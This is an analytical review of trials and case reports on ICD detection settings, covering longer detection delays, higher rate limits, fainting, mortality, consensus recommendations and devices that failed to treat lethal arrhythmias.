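ADVANCE III resolved most of the doubts about the earlier comparisons. Between 2008 and 2010, researchers at 94 centres assigned 1,902 patients receiving their first device to a detection count of either 30 of 40 beats or 18 of 24. Three quarters had no previous sustained arrhythmia. Cardiac Rhythm News' *Nominal ICD settings are “probably too conservative”* reports that both groups had the same treatment settings, so researchers could attribute the difference between the groups to the delay. For rhythms between about 188 and 300 beats per minute, the device tried pacing while it charged. It went straight to a shock for anything faster.

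The extra delay was shorter than in RELEVANT because the comparison group already waited for 18 beats, which had been the longer option in EMPIRIC and was standard by 2008. The 12 extra beats take 3.6 seconds at 200 beats per minute.

Over a median of 12 months, devices with the long count delivered 346 treatments and those with the standard count delivered 557. The treatment rate was 37% lower with the long count, at 42 rather than 67 per 100 patient-years. The evidence for this reduction comes mostly from pacing. Shocks of all kinds were an estimated 23% less frequent, but the confidence interval just included no effect. The difference in first inappropriate shocks was clearer, with 5.1 per 100 patient-years under the long count and 11.6 under the standard count.

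Deaths were slightly less common with the long count (5.5 versus 6.3 per 100 patient-years), but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. The American College of Cardiology's *ADVANCEIII Trial Shows Better Outcomes With Long Detection Programming* (2017) reports better survival with the long count among the 545 patients, fewer than a third of the total, whose device had a single wire in the ventricle. A survival benefit in one subgroup of a trial with no clear overall benefit is weak evidence, especially since nothing obvious in how the device counts beats would explain it.

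PROVIDE was another randomised trial, in patients who had not yet had a sustained arrhythmia. *HRS*, a Cardiovascular Business report from a Heart Rhythm Society meeting, describes fewer shocks after a set of programming changes. Like PREPARE, the trial is better evidence for less reactive programming in general than for any particular number of beats.

### Did more patients faint?

The main fear about waiting was that patients would faint before the device acted. ADVANCE III found no statistically significant increase in arrhythmic fainting, but an increase remains possible. The rate was 3.1 per 100 patient-years with the long count and 1.9 with the standard one, a ratio of 1.60. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.76 to 3.41, so the longer delay could have done anything from cutting fainting by about a quarter to more than tripling it.

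These rates correspond to about 25 faints in one group and 16 in the other. By a standard approximation, a trial needs about 140 faints in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 60% increase, so ADVANCE III would have had to be more than three times as large.

If the observed difference were real, then per 100 patient-years the longer count would cause about 1.2 extra faints and prevent 25 treatments, or one extra faint for every 21 treatments avoided. Many patients would accept that, although someone who drives or works on ladders might not. The trial supports the longer count because the benefit is large and any harm is probably small, though it does not rule out harm.

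### What pooling the trials can add

*Inappropriate ICD Shocks in Pediatric and Congenital Heart Disease Patients* cites two meta-analyses of less reactive programming, each combining the results of several studies. Both found fewer inappropriate shocks and lower mortality, without an increase in fainting.

Combining studies is most useful for fainting, because no single trial recorded enough cases. It is also reasonable for inappropriate shocks, because studies with different devices and patients found effects in the same direction. The combined result for mortality needs more caution, because the trials found effects of different sizes and did not all test the same change.

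Averaging two of the randomised trials doesn't show how many beats a device should count. In ADVANCE III, the hazard ratio for death was 0.87, and the published P value implies a confidence interval from about 0.58 to 1.30. For MADIT-RIT, the large trial that also tested a higher rate limit, De Sensi and colleagues give a ratio of 0.45 for the patients with that limit. Weighting the two results by their precision gives about 0.71, with an interval from about 0.51 to 0.99. This suggests a 29% lower death rate, but ADVANCE III alone shows no clear reduction, and the lower mortality in MADIT-RIT followed a change mainly in the rate limit.

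The delay works somewhat differently across devices. Medtronic's count 30 of 40 intervals in the VF zone, while Boston Scientific's start a timer. A pooled estimate can support acting less readily in general, but a clinician who wants a setting for one model needs evidence from that model or a careful translation of results from others. Commercial interests are also common in this literature. Medtronic made the devices used in EMPIRIC, PREPARE and RELEVANT, and three of the six people who wrote EMPIRIC's design paper worked for the company.

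A commentator on PREPARE pointed to a trend towards fewer deaths with the new settings, which would fit the idea that shocks injure the heart. Bruce Wilkoff, who led the study, called the idea that needless shocks cause deaths intriguing but said that "this is not the study to prove that point", according to MDedge.

### Patients who have already had a dangerous arrhythmia

Most of this evidence comes from primary-prevention patients. Secondary-prevention patients have already survived a cardiac arrest or a sustained VT, and a fast rhythm in them is more likely to be dangerous. That higher probability (p) could justify acting sooner. ADVANCE III included only about 475 secondary-prevention patients.

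PainFREE SST later tested longer detection in secondary prevention patients. In *Extended detection time to reduce shocks is safe*, Sterns, Meine and colleagues describe it as the largest randomised comparison of standard and prolonged detection in this group, with 705 patients. The counts were again 18 of 24 and 30 of 40, and they concluded that the longer one was safe. At the fainting rates seen in ADVANCE III, though, 705 patients would have only about 18 arrhythmic faints in a year, so a trial of this size can rule out a large increase in fainting but not a modest one.

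A smaller comparison by Hayashi and colleagues, summarised in *Safety and Efficacy of an Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator (ICD)*, looked back at 65 secondary-prevention patients under conventional settings and under settings that combined long counts with high rate limits. The devices delivered 281 treatments with the conventional settings, 56 of them inappropriate, and 33 with the long counts and high limits, four of them inappropriate. The difference is large, but a few patients with repeated VT can account for much of such totals, and the patients' health or medication may have changed between the two periods.

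### Waiting for sixty beats

Doctors in Utrecht then doubled the count again in the ENHANCED-ICD study, which gave 60 patients a setting of 60 of 80 beats. At 200 beats per minute, 60 beats take 18 seconds, not including charging time. Nearly half were secondary-prevention patients. Because the risk was unknown, the researchers planned to stop early if they counted more than a set number of faints and other serious events that the programming might have caused. Mastenbroek and colleagues describe a patient whose VT lasted more than 30 beats and then ended by itself, so even the long count used in ADVANCE III would have led to treatment.

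*Reducing Unnecessary Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Therapy With ENHANCED Programming* (2025) followed the same 60 people for a median of 9.4 years. The setting spared ten of them at least one unnecessary treatment and lowered the overall treatment rate by about 26%. Only two patients received inappropriate therapy, and none died of an arrhythmia. Six fainted, a rate of 1.63 per 100 patient-years.

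The second doubling appears to help less than the first, as expected if most self-terminating episodes end within 30 beats. The safety record is encouraging, but with no arrhythmic deaths among only 60 patients, the true risk of arrhythmic death over the period could still be as high as about 5%. The study also had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether any of the six people who fainted would have stayed conscious if the device had acted sooner.

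## MADIT-RIT: a randomised test of higher thresholds and longer delays

ADVANCE III changed only how long the device waited. MADIT-RIT (the Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy) tested a longer delay and a higher heart-rate limit in separate groups, comparing each with conventional settings.

Arthur Moss of the University of Rochester and colleagues enrolled 1,500 patients at 98 hospitals in the United States, Canada, Europe, Israel and Japan between 2009 and 2011. Follow-up averaged 1.4 years, according to *AHA*, Cardiovascular Business' report from the meeting where the team presented the results. All were primary-prevention patients and received a device with a wire in the atrium as well as the ventricle. Boston Scientific, which made the devices, paid for the trial.

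The primary endpoint was each patient's first inappropriate therapy, either pacing or a shock. An independent panel reviewed the stored recordings to decide which therapies were inappropriate. The treating doctors knew each patient's settings, which matters little for counting deaths but could have affected how they cared for patients or recorded fainting.

### Three ways to set the same device

| Heart rate (beats per minute) | Conventional (514 patients) | High-rate (500 patients) | Delayed (486 patients) |
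|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Monitor only | Treat after 60 seconds |
| 200–249 | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds |
| 250 and above | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |

The device's initial check for fast beats adds 2.4 seconds at 200 beats per minute. The full wait at that rate was therefore 3.4 seconds (about 11 beats) in the conventional group, 4.9 seconds (16 beats) in the high-rate group and 14.4 seconds (48 beats) in the delayed group. The conventional settings acted even sooner than the older 12-beat count, so they were an easy standard to beat. The high-rate group waited slightly less than the 18 beats in ADVANCE III's standard setting, so its results come largely from the higher rate limit.

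The delayed group's devices wait longer when the rhythm is less dangerous. At 180 beats per minute, SVT is common and many patients with VT are still conscious, so waiting a minute usually does little harm and gives the rhythm time to end. Above 250, the rhythm may well be VF, so the device waits only 2.5 seconds. In the inequality p > C / (B + C), a faster rhythm starts with a higher p, and B falls more quickly during the wait, both of which favour a shorter delay.

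The two new settings differ most for a VT at 180 beats per minute that does not stop by itself. A conventional device would treat it after about five seconds and a delayed one after about a minute, but a high-rate device would never treat it. If a VT at 210 ended by itself after six seconds, the high-rate device would treat it unnecessarily and the delayed one would not.

The groups also differed in their use of discriminators, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)*. The conventional group had them between 170 and 199 beats per minute, and the delayed group had them up to 249. The delayed group's results therefore reflect both longer waiting and wider use of discriminators. Waiting alone would not always prevent therapy for atrial fibrillation, which can easily last more than a minute,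 so some of the delayed group's benefit probably came from the discriminators.

### Four fifths fewer patients with false treatment

| Outcome | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with inappropriate therapy | 105 (20.4%) | 21 (4.2%) | 26 (5.3%) |
| Total inappropriate therapies | 998 | 75 | 264 |
| Patients with inappropriate pacing | 104 (20.2%) | 20 (4.0%) | 25 (5.1%) |
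| Patients with an inappropriate shock | 31 (6.0%) | 14 (2.8%) | 15 (3.1%) |
| Patients with appropriate therapy | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Deaths | 34 (6.6%) | 16 (3.2%) | 21 (4.3%) |
| Patients who fainted | 23 (4.5%) | 22 (4.4%) | 22 (4.5%) |

The hazard ratios below compare each new setting with the conventional one, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
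| First inappropriate therapy | 0.21 (0.13–0.34) | 0.24 (0.15–0.40) |
| Death | 0.45 (0.24–0.85) | 0.56 (0.30–1.02) |
| First faint | 1.32 (0.71–2.47) | 1.09 (0.58–2.05) |

The high-rate setting lowered the share of patients who received inappropriate therapy by 16.2 percentage points, so using it in about six patients prevented inappropriate therapy in one of them during the trial. The delayed setting lowered the share by 15.1 points, or one patient in about seven.

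The two new settings differed more in the total number of false treatments than in the number of patients affected. The 26 affected patients in the delayed group received about ten false treatments each, much like those in the conventional group, while the 21 in the high-rate group received fewer than four each. A likely reason is that if a patient's atrial fibrillation outlasts the delay and gets past the discriminators once, it will probably do so again. A limit of 200 beats per minute prevents treatment of every such episode that stays below it. But a few patients can account for much of the total, so the difference between 264 false treatments in the delayed group and 75 in the high-rate group is less certain than it looks.

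### Mostly pacing, not shocks

Most of the avoided therapy was pacing. The high-rate setting cut the share of patients with inappropriate pacing by four fifths, but the share with an inappropriate shock by only about half. About 31 patients needed the high-rate setting, or 34 the delayed one, for one patient to avoid an inappropriate shock. Appropriate shocks did not differ significantly between the groups.

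Avoiding pacing may be worth much less to patients than avoiding a shock. *Effects of implantable cardioverter/defibrillator shock and antitachycardia pacing on anxiety* (Perini, Kutyifa and colleagues, 2017) studied 1,268 of the trial's patients nine months after they received the device. Patients who had two or more shocks were more anxious, whether the shocks were appropriate or not, and so were those who had two or more appropriate bursts of pacing. A general questionnaire on quality of life showed no significant change. Only 16 patients had received repeated inappropriate shocks, and illness could have caused both the therapy and the anxiety, so the study is modest evidence of how false treatment affects patients.

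The case for the new settings therefore depends partly on whether unneeded pacing does physical harm.

### Appropriate therapy fell too

Appropriate therapy fell from 22% of patients with conventional settings to 9% and 6% with the two new settings, so the new settings did more than prevent mistakes about the type of rhythm. Moss and colleagues concluded that the conventional devices had treated many episodes of VT that would have ended on their own, and that this therapy could in retrospect be considered unnecessary.

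That explanation is incomplete for the high-rate group, because those devices could not treat any VT between 170 and 199 beats per minute. Appropriate therapy would have fallen even if every such episode had continued for hours. The cardiologist John DiMarco (2013) points out in *Preventing Inappropriate ICD Shocks* that the trial's report does not mention whether any patients had slow, sustained VT without fainting, but expects this to be unusual in primary-prevention patients.

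In *Reassessing the role of antitachycardia pacing in fast ventricular arrhythmias*, Schuger, Daubert and colleagues (2021) largely removed this problem by studying only ventricular rhythms of at least 200 beats per minute, which the devices in all three groups treated. They counted each patient's first appropriate therapy.

| Ventricular rhythms of at least 200 beats per minute | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
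|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before treatment | 3.4 seconds | 4.9 seconds | 14.4 seconds |
| Patients treated | 59 (11.5%) | 33 (6.6%) | 23 (4.7%) |
| Paced first | 54 | 21 | 12 |
| Rhythm ended after pacing alone | 41 (76%) | 14 (67%) | 7 (58%) |
| Finally needed a shock | 18 (3.5%) | 19 (3.8%) | 16 (3.3%) |

The delays in the table apply to rhythms between 200 and 249 beats per minute. Waiting an extra 1.5 seconds, about five beats, nearly halved the number of patients treated but hardly changed the share who eventually needed a shock. At the delayed group's treatment rate, about 24 patients in the conventional group would have been treated instead of 59. By this estimate, around 35 of the 59 received therapy they did not need.

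The success rate of pacing also fell with a longer delay, from 76% to 58%, much as it had between PainFREE Rx II and ADVANCE III, but the 58% comes from only 12 patients.

Schuger and colleagues treat the delay as the only difference between the groups at these rates, but the delayed group also had additional discriminators, which could also have withheld treatment from some real VT. Discriminators can't explain the drop in the high-rate group, which had none.

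### When pacing causes the arrhythmia

In SVT, the ventricles usually have no loop of current for pacing to break. Early pacing pulses can reach muscle that has only partly recovered from the previous beat, and the current may travel around the unrecovered area and start a loop. In some MADIT-RIT patients, false pacing turned a harmless rhythm into a dangerous ventricular one, and the device then had to deliver a shock.

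That shock is appropriate by the usual definition, because a real ventricular arrhythmia was present when the device delivered it. A count of inappropriate shocks can therefore leave out some of the harm caused by a low trigger threshold. A doctor who looked only at the end of the recording might even conclude that the device had saved the patient.

Schuger and colleagues think pacing uncommonly leads to shocks, because the number of patients who needed a shock for a fast ventricular rhythm stayed about the same despite far less pacing. A large effect is therefore unlikely. But the conventional and delayed groups differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval of roughly −2 to 2.5, so pacing could have led to shocks in one or two patients per hundred without this showing up in the comparison.

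A later trial, APPRAISE ATP, tested pacing directly under modern delays. Schuger, Joung and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Antitachycardia Pacing in Primary Prevention Patients*, randomly assigned 2,595 people to receive either one burst of pacing before any shock or shocks alone, and followed them for an average of 38 months. Pacing delayed the first shock, and 129 patients in the pacing group received at least one shock, compared with 178 in the shock-only group. The total number of shocks did not differ significantly between the groups (12.3 and 14.9 per 100 patient-years).

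The American College of Cardiology's *Assessment of Primary Prevention Patients Receiving an ICD–Systematic Evaluation of ATP* (2024) gives a possible reason. Pacing ended 54% of the VT episodes it treated and accelerated 3.7%. Arrhythmia storms, clusters of repeated VT or VF, were more than twice as frequent in the pacing group as in the shock-only group (5.3 versus 2.3 per 100 patients; hazard ratio 2.26, confidence interval 1.18 to 4.30). Because patients were randomly assigned, this is better evidence that pacing provokes arrhythmias than individual recordings are. Part of the difference could still be due to how episodes were counted, if brief episodes that ended during charging in the shock-only group were recorded as treated episodes in the pacing group.

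This risk matters most when p is low, because most of the patients who run it have nothing to gain from the pacing.

### Did the new settings save lives?

Mortality was 55% lower in the high-rate group and 44% lower in the delayed group than with conventional settings, although Moss and colleagues had worried that less reactive settings might slightly increase deaths. The American College of Cardiology called MADIT-RIT the first trial to show lower mortality from programming alone. Taken at face value, the high-rate setting prevented one death for every 29 patients during the trial, at no cost.

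The evidence on deaths is much weaker than the evidence on false treatment. Only 50 people died in the conventional and high-rate groups combined. In a simple comparison of the counts, four more deaths among the 500 high-rate patients would have made the difference between the groups statistically insignificant.

Mortality was also a secondary endpoint, and the researchers compared two new settings with the conventional one without adjusting for the extra chance of a false finding. A common correction divides the usual P value limit of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.025 for two. Only the high-rate result (P = 0.01) meets that limit, since the delayed result has a P value of 0.06. Counting the two comparisons for fainting as well lowers the limit to 0.0125, and the published confidence interval for the high-rate group implies a P value slightly above that, at about 0.013.

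A small trial that finds a significant effect also tends to exaggerate it. With 50 deaths, MADIT-RIT could have found a significant difference only if mortality appeared to fall by more than about 40%, so it would have overestimated any smaller reduction it detected. *Impact of programming strategies aimed at reducing nonessential implantable cardioverter defibrillator therapies* (2014) pooled MADIT-RIT with EMPIRIC, ADVANCE III and PROVIDE, and found 26% lower mortality, with an interval from 11% to 40%. That estimate is probably closer to the truth than 55%, although it includes the MADIT-RIT deaths. A trial would need around 350 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a 26% reduction.

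It is also unclear how the settings could have prevented so many deaths. Moss and colleagues suggested that fewer inappropriate shocks meant less damage to the heart. But the high-rate group had 17 fewer patients with an inappropriate shock and 18 fewer deaths than the conventional group. Avoiding these shocks could explain nearly all of the difference in deaths only if every patient who avoided one would otherwise have died from it.

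Pacing affected many more people, so it is a more plausible cause. *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator programming* (Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, 2014) examined all 71 deaths in the trial, of which 40 were cardiac, 23 had other causes and eight were unexplained. Patients who had received inappropriate therapy of either kind died at 2.61 times the rate of others (interval 1.28 to 5.31). Such therapy reached 20% of the conventional group and 4% of the high-rate group. If it caused all of the excess deaths, and the effect began on the first day of the trial, mortality would be only about 24% higher in the conventional group than in the high-rate group. Even at the top of the interval it would be about 59% higher, whereas the trial found that it more than doubled.

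Ruwald and colleagues also found that conventional programming doubled the risk of death compared with high-rate programming (hazard ratio 2.0, interval 1.06 to 3.71) after accounting for the therapies patients received. The trial's original result, inverted to make the same comparison, is a ratio of about 2.2. If those therapies were the main reason for the extra deaths, accounting for them should have brought the ratio much closer to 1. Either the settings affected survival in some way the records did not capture, or a good part of the difference was due to chance, which seems the simpler explanation for at least some of it.

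Findings from other studies conflict on whether unneeded pacing increases the risk of death. *Impact of Shocks on Mortality in Patients with Ischemic or Dilated Cardiomyopathy* found a higher death rate after inappropriate pacing in patients with dilated hearts (hazard ratio 3.4), but not across all its patients. Ruwald and colleagues found no increase after appropriate pacing alone, but their estimate was imprecise (hazard ratio 1.02, confidence interval 0.36 to 2.88). In APPRAISE ATP, the hazard ratio for death with pacing was 1.15 (confidence interval 0.94 to 1.41). This is evidence against a large danger from a single late burst of pacing, but the conventional devices in MADIT-RIT paced much earlier and more often.

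The pooled analysis of five trials, including MADIT-RIT, also found no significant link between inappropriate pacing and death. It had 561 patients with inappropriate therapy, compared with 152 in MADIT-RIT alone. MDedge's *Underlying heart rhythm, not ICD shocks, drives mortality* reports that the risk of death was highest after a shock for fast VT that pacing had failed to stop (hazard ratio 3.05), possibly because these patients have the most diseased hearts.

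The trial better supports the more modest conclusion that the new settings did not make deaths much more common. The upper ends of the two intervals are 0.85 and 1.02, so the data are hard to reconcile with a substantial increase in mortality.

### Fainting remains uncertain

Almost the same number of people fainted in each group, but the trial could not rule out a large difference in risk. The hazard ratio for the high-rate group was 1.32, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.47, so the setting could have cut the risk of fainting by nearly a third or raised it by almost 150%. At the upper end, about 11% of patients would have fainted instead of 4.5%, or about six more per hundred. The high-rate setting spared 16 per hundred a false treatment, mostly pacing they might not have noticed. Some patients, such as those who drive for a living, would reject that trade.

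The hazard ratio is oddly far above 1, given that the counts are nearly equal. A model that compares patients within subgroups can give a different answer from the raw totals, especially with few events. The totals alone give a ratio of 0.98 with an interval from about 0.55 to 1.76, which is still consistent with a large increase. The two groups had 45 faints combined, and a trial would need about 400 faints to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of 32%.

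Total fainting is also an imprecise measure of missed arrhythmias because, as DiMarco notes, people with weak hearts faint for reasons other than VT. If a third of the faints came from arrhythmias, doubling those faints would raise the total by only a third, too little for this trial to detect.

### Waiting for certainty

Bruce Wilkoff, who had led PREPARE, wrote an editorial that accompanied the trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. As quoted by Cardiovascular Business, he said doctors should stop favouring quick detection and adopt the principle of "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". He accepted that this would cause "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias" but argued that it would reduce illness and improve survival overall.

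Wilkoff admits that some patients will be worse off under the change, which is more candid than claiming that waiting is safe. But "certainty" overstates what the trial tested. The high-rate devices still acted within about five seconds, without discriminators, and gave 21 patients false treatment. The trial shows the benefit of requiring more evidence than the conventional settings did, but not of waiting until no doubt remains.

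The argument also depends on the mortality result. If the settings had no effect on deaths from other causes, the high-rate group's gain would be 16 fewer patients per hundred with false treatment, including three spared a shock. One additional death per hundred from a missed arrhythmia could outweigh that. The trial makes a net loss of life unlikely, but it could not show how many patients died because their device delayed treatment. Doctors later reported lethal rhythms that devices had left untreated.

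Moss preferred the high-rate setting to the delayed one. In an interview for CardioExchange's *A New Era in ICD Therapy* (2012), Moss said that it was much simpler to program and that patients given it had fared best, but acknowledged that the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Simplicity helps when thousands of clinicians have to enter the settings correctly. But the delayed setting will eventually treat a slow VT that doesn't stop, provided the discriminators recognise it.

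The choice also depends on the patient, although Sedláček, Ruwald and colleagues (2015) found that both settings reduced therapy whether or not coronary disease had caused the weak heart. The trial excluded people with permanent atrial fibrillation, who may receive more false treatment, and people with a previous sustained VT, whose next episode may be slower than 200 beats per minute. DiMarco observed that manufacturers' default settings were better suited to patients with a previous sustained VT, although most American patients were receiving their devices for primary prevention. DiMarco suggested that manufacturers change the defaults and leave doctors free to adjust them.

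## From trial settings to general rules, and the lethal rhythms left untreated

By 2015 the trials had convinced most heart-rhythm specialists that defibrillators acted too readily. Doctors still needed advice for every make of device, including those no trial had tested. Wilkoff and colleagues provided it in the 2015 consensus statement, for which 35 specialists voted on 32 recommendations. Each recommendation needed the support of more than 80% of the specialists.

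For primary prevention, they advised that a fast rhythm should last 6 to 12 seconds, or 30 beats, before the device responds, and that the slowest rate it treats should be between 185 and 200 beats per minute. Both recommendations received the highest grades for benefit and quality of evidence. Until recently, default settings had started treatment after about 3 to 5 seconds.

The committee recommended the same delay for secondary prevention, on weaker evidence. It advised setting the rate limit at least 10 beats per minute below the rate of the patient's known VT, and no higher than 200. That advice rested on expert opinion, because no trial had randomly assigned rate limits to such patients.

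Wilkoff and colleagues acknowledged gaps in the evidence on delay. Researchers had followed roughly 7,000 patients for a fairly short time and included few of the most severely ill, so they could easily have missed rare failures. Nobody had studied how a longer delay combines with the slower charging of an ageing battery.

The largest gap was that each trial had used a single manufacturer's devices. To write general advice, the committee converted beat counts into seconds and chose a range of rate limits. It warned that this involved "some compromises and potential pitfalls" and encouraged doctors to prefer settings proven on devices from the same manufacturer. An online appendix gave examples for each manufacturer. The table shows what trials had tested, according to Thøgersen and colleagues and the consensus statement.

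| Maker | Highest rate limit tested (beats per minute) | Wait tested with it |
|---|---|---|
| Medtronic | 188 | 30 of 40 beats |
| St. Jude Medical (now Abbott) | 180 | 25 beats |
| Boston Scientific | 200 | About 5 seconds |
| Biotronik | None | None |

A doctor who set a St. Jude device to 200 beats per minute was following the general recommendation, but no trial had tested that limit on a St. Jude device.

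### Ten patients whose devices did not act in time

Thøgersen and colleagues collected ten cases from four hospitals between April 2015 and January 2017. The patients, the youngest of whom was 14, were living at home or otherwise mobile, had no acute illness and had a life expectancy of more than a year. Their devices were working normally. Five died of untreated VF, four needed shocks from an external defibrillator, and one received a late shock from his own device after it had cancelled earlier ones.

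Eight of the ten patients had devices with rate limits that complied with the general recommendations. For seven of those eight, no published trial had tested the limit on that manufacturer's devices. Doctors had induced VF in eight of the patients at implantation to check that the device would recognise it, and all eight devices had passed.

The simplest failure involved a 62-year-old man whose Medtronic device treated rhythms above 200 beats per minute once 30 of 40 beats were fast. His VT ran at roughly 180 to 210. Only some intervals were shorter than the 300-millisecond cut-off, so the count never reached 30. Over 46 minutes, the device recorded several brief episodes as having ended by themselves, while the VT deteriorated towards VF and the man died. A limit of 182, which PREPARE had tested on Medtronic devices, would have led to treatment.

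### How the rate limit, the counter and the sensing interact

Missed beats can make VF look slower than it is, which is a bigger problem when the rate limit is higher. Suppose a patient's VF produces a signal every 160 milliseconds. If the device misses one, it measures a single interval of 320 milliseconds. That interval counts as fast with a limit of 182 beats per minute (330 milliseconds) but as slow with a limit of 200 (300 milliseconds).

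If the device misses every fourth signal, a third of the intervals it measures are 320 milliseconds long. At the lower limit, these still count as fast, so a 30-of-40 counter finishes after 30 intervals. At the higher limit, they count as slow, and the counter never finishes because it allows only a quarter of intervals to be slow. Boston Scientific's method allows up to 40% once an episode has begun, so its timer would keep running. This is one reason a limit of 200 that worked in MADIT-RIT, on Boston Scientific devices, might fail on a Medtronic device.

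A low rate limit does not guarantee treatment. An 87-year-old man had a Medtronic device that treated VT from 150 beats per minute, but only after 32 consecutive fast intervals. During his VF, occasional long intervals kept resetting the count to zero. If each interval had a 10% chance of appearing slow, a given run of 32 would have only about a 3% chance of appearing entirely fast. His VF also did not meet the more tolerant 30-of-40 count in the faster zones, and he died.

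The rule for ending an episode can matter as much as the rule for starting one. The patient whose shock was cancelled after an 8.4-second charge was a 66-year-old man with a St. Jude device, which ended an episode after five slow intervals. His limit was 190 beats per minute, or 315 milliseconds, so the device counted the last of the five, at 332 milliseconds, as slow. At the tested limit of 180 beats per minute, or 333 milliseconds, the device would not have counted it as slow and would have delivered the shock. Two months earlier, the same device had recognised VF and stopped it with a single shock.

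Thøgersen and colleagues also suspect the settings that St. Jude devices used to avoid counting the heart's recovery wave as an extra beat. These settings make the device less sensitive just after a large signal, when the next VF signal may be small.

Discriminators contributed to one death. A 75-year-old man had a Biotronik device whose onset test required the heart rate to rise by 20% before it would label a rhythm VT. His VT began with a measured increase of 19%, so the device labelled it SVT. Thirteen minutes later he was in VF, but the device missed some beats and measured the rate as 217 beats per minute, a rate at which it still applied its stability test. That test treated irregularity as a sign of atrial fibrillation, and VF is irregular, so the device withheld treatment.

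In seven of the eight patients for whom Thøgersen and colleagues could identify the starting rhythm, the emergency began as VT that the device left untreated. In at least four of those seven, settings tested on that maker's devices would have treated the VT before it became VF. A long VT can disturb the heart's chemistry and conduction, making the VF that follows slower and harder to sense. Doctors who choose a high limit generally expect a dangerous slow VT to turn into VF that the device will recognise. Waiting for that change can weaken the evidence the device needs, a risk that the trials' rationale for waiting did not emphasise.

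Two of the ten patients had limits outside the recommendations. The 14-year-old's doctors had raised his limit after a procedure that seemed to have cured his slower VT, and another patient's doctors had not adjusted the limit after changing his drugs.

Tested settings did not prevent every failure either. A 67-year-old man with a Boston Scientific device, set within the range that MADIT-RIT had tested, received six shocks for VF that kept returning. The signals became smaller each time until the device no longer recognised them. Paramedics revived him, and he recovered fully. The finding of Thøgersen and colleagues therefore applies only to the first shock. They found no patient who failed to receive it in time when a trial had validated the patient's settings on the same maker's devices.

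The researchers selected these patients because their devices had failed, so the cases show how failures happen but not how often. They also did not compare tested settings with the more restrictive ones. They urged doctors to use tested settings where these exist, even if the appendix permits others, but did not ask them to abandon the consensus recommendations.

### The 2019 update and the change of factory settings

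Stiles and colleagues revised the manufacturer-specific appendix in 2019. They acknowledged reports of harm in patients whose devices followed the earlier version, and adjusted the recommendations to make such events less likely. They expected some harm when balancing risks, and maintained that the trial evidence was strong enough to apply beyond the devices tested. The new settings still did not necessarily match those used in trials or preferred by manufacturers.

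Doctors had been slow to adopt the original advice. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* (Martini, Kalscheur and colleagues, 2022) cites an American study of devices implanted before the MADIT-RIT results. Within 20 months of the publication of those results, doctors had reprogrammed 64% of the devices but had given only 2% the trial's high-rate or delayed settings.

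In June 2020 Boston Scientific changed its factory settings to make high-rate programming easier to adopt. *Adherence to consensus-based implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming and impact on therapy delivery* (Perrotta, Calò and colleagues, 2026) examined the initial settings of 4,021 of the company's devices at 27 Italian centres.

| Initial setting | Before 2020 (2,286 devices) | 2023 (471 devices) |
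|---|---|---|
| Lowest VT zone set to monitor only | 18% | 88% |
| VF zone above 200 beats per minute, with a delay above 2.5 seconds | 22% | 61% |
| Next VT zone set to monitor only | 19% | 23% |
| All high-rate criteria met | 8 devices (0.3%) | 73 devices (15%) |

The timing suggests that the factory settings had a much larger effect than several years of published advice. Doctors seem to have accepted the new default for the slowest rhythms, but most still wanted the device to treat rhythms in the next zone up. Only 14 of the 4,021 devices used the full delayed strategy. Later adjustments raised the number of devices meeting all the high-rate criteria only from 179 to 183 during follow-up.

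Devices that met the criteria were less likely to deliver treatment (hazard ratio 0.53) or a first shock (0.49). Perrotta and colleagues, two of whom work for Boston Scientific, had no data on deaths or fainting and could not separate false from correct treatment. They also couldn't tell which patients had already had a dangerous arrhythmia, as around 15% of Italian recipients have. Doctors may have had good reason to keep a lower limit for those patients.

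*Contemporary adherence to therapy restrictive implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming* (Saleh, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) found a similar reluctance across several makers' devices. It looked at 1,815 European patients who had received a device for primary prevention between 2018 and 2022. The settings of 69% did not meet the recommended standard, and 35% of devices could treat rhythms at 180 beats per minute or slower. The share that fell short of the standard was 48% among devices with what the paper calls probabilistic counters, presumably the 30-of-40 kind, and the totals imply about 83% for the rest.

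A clinic can do much better by making reprogramming routine. Martini and colleagues describe a clinic that applied a standard set of long delays and high limits to all 193 eligible patients. None received inappropriate therapy, compared with 6 of 254 earlier patients, and death rates were similar. The group was too small to reveal a rare failure to treat VF.

### Deaths that came to light by accident

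Barts Heart Centre in London adopted its own version of the 2015 recommendations, with shocks available from 200 beats per minute. Monkhouse and colleagues report in *When ICDs Do Not Deliver* that an internal review in 2020 found no undetected ventricular arrhythmia in 849 patients over an average of 20 months. Reassured, the clinic kept using the settings for its more than 4,000 patients. It later identified six patients who had died unexpectedly without the shocks they needed. Staff learned of these failures only because the devices happened to transmit their data after the patients died.

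The two findings are compatible. With no cases in 849 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.35%, or 14 in 4,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. A device that does not recognise an arrhythmia may also fail to record it, so a review of stored episodes could miss the failure. After the 66-year-old man's device cancelled his shock, for example, it stored nothing more until paramedics arrived, even though he was still in VF.

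Goldstein, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Sudden Unexpected Death in Patients With Implanted Cardiac Defibrillators*, studied sudden deaths in MADIT-CRT, a trial of defibrillators that also coordinate the two ventricles. According to Monkhouse and colleagues, 6 of the 24 devices examined after death had responded unsatisfactorily. Four had not treated the arrhythmia effectively, and the other two had caused a fatal arrhythmia by pacing. MADIT-CRT's main results appeared in 2009, before the new settings became standard advice, so these deaths cannot simply be blamed on the 2015 recommendations.

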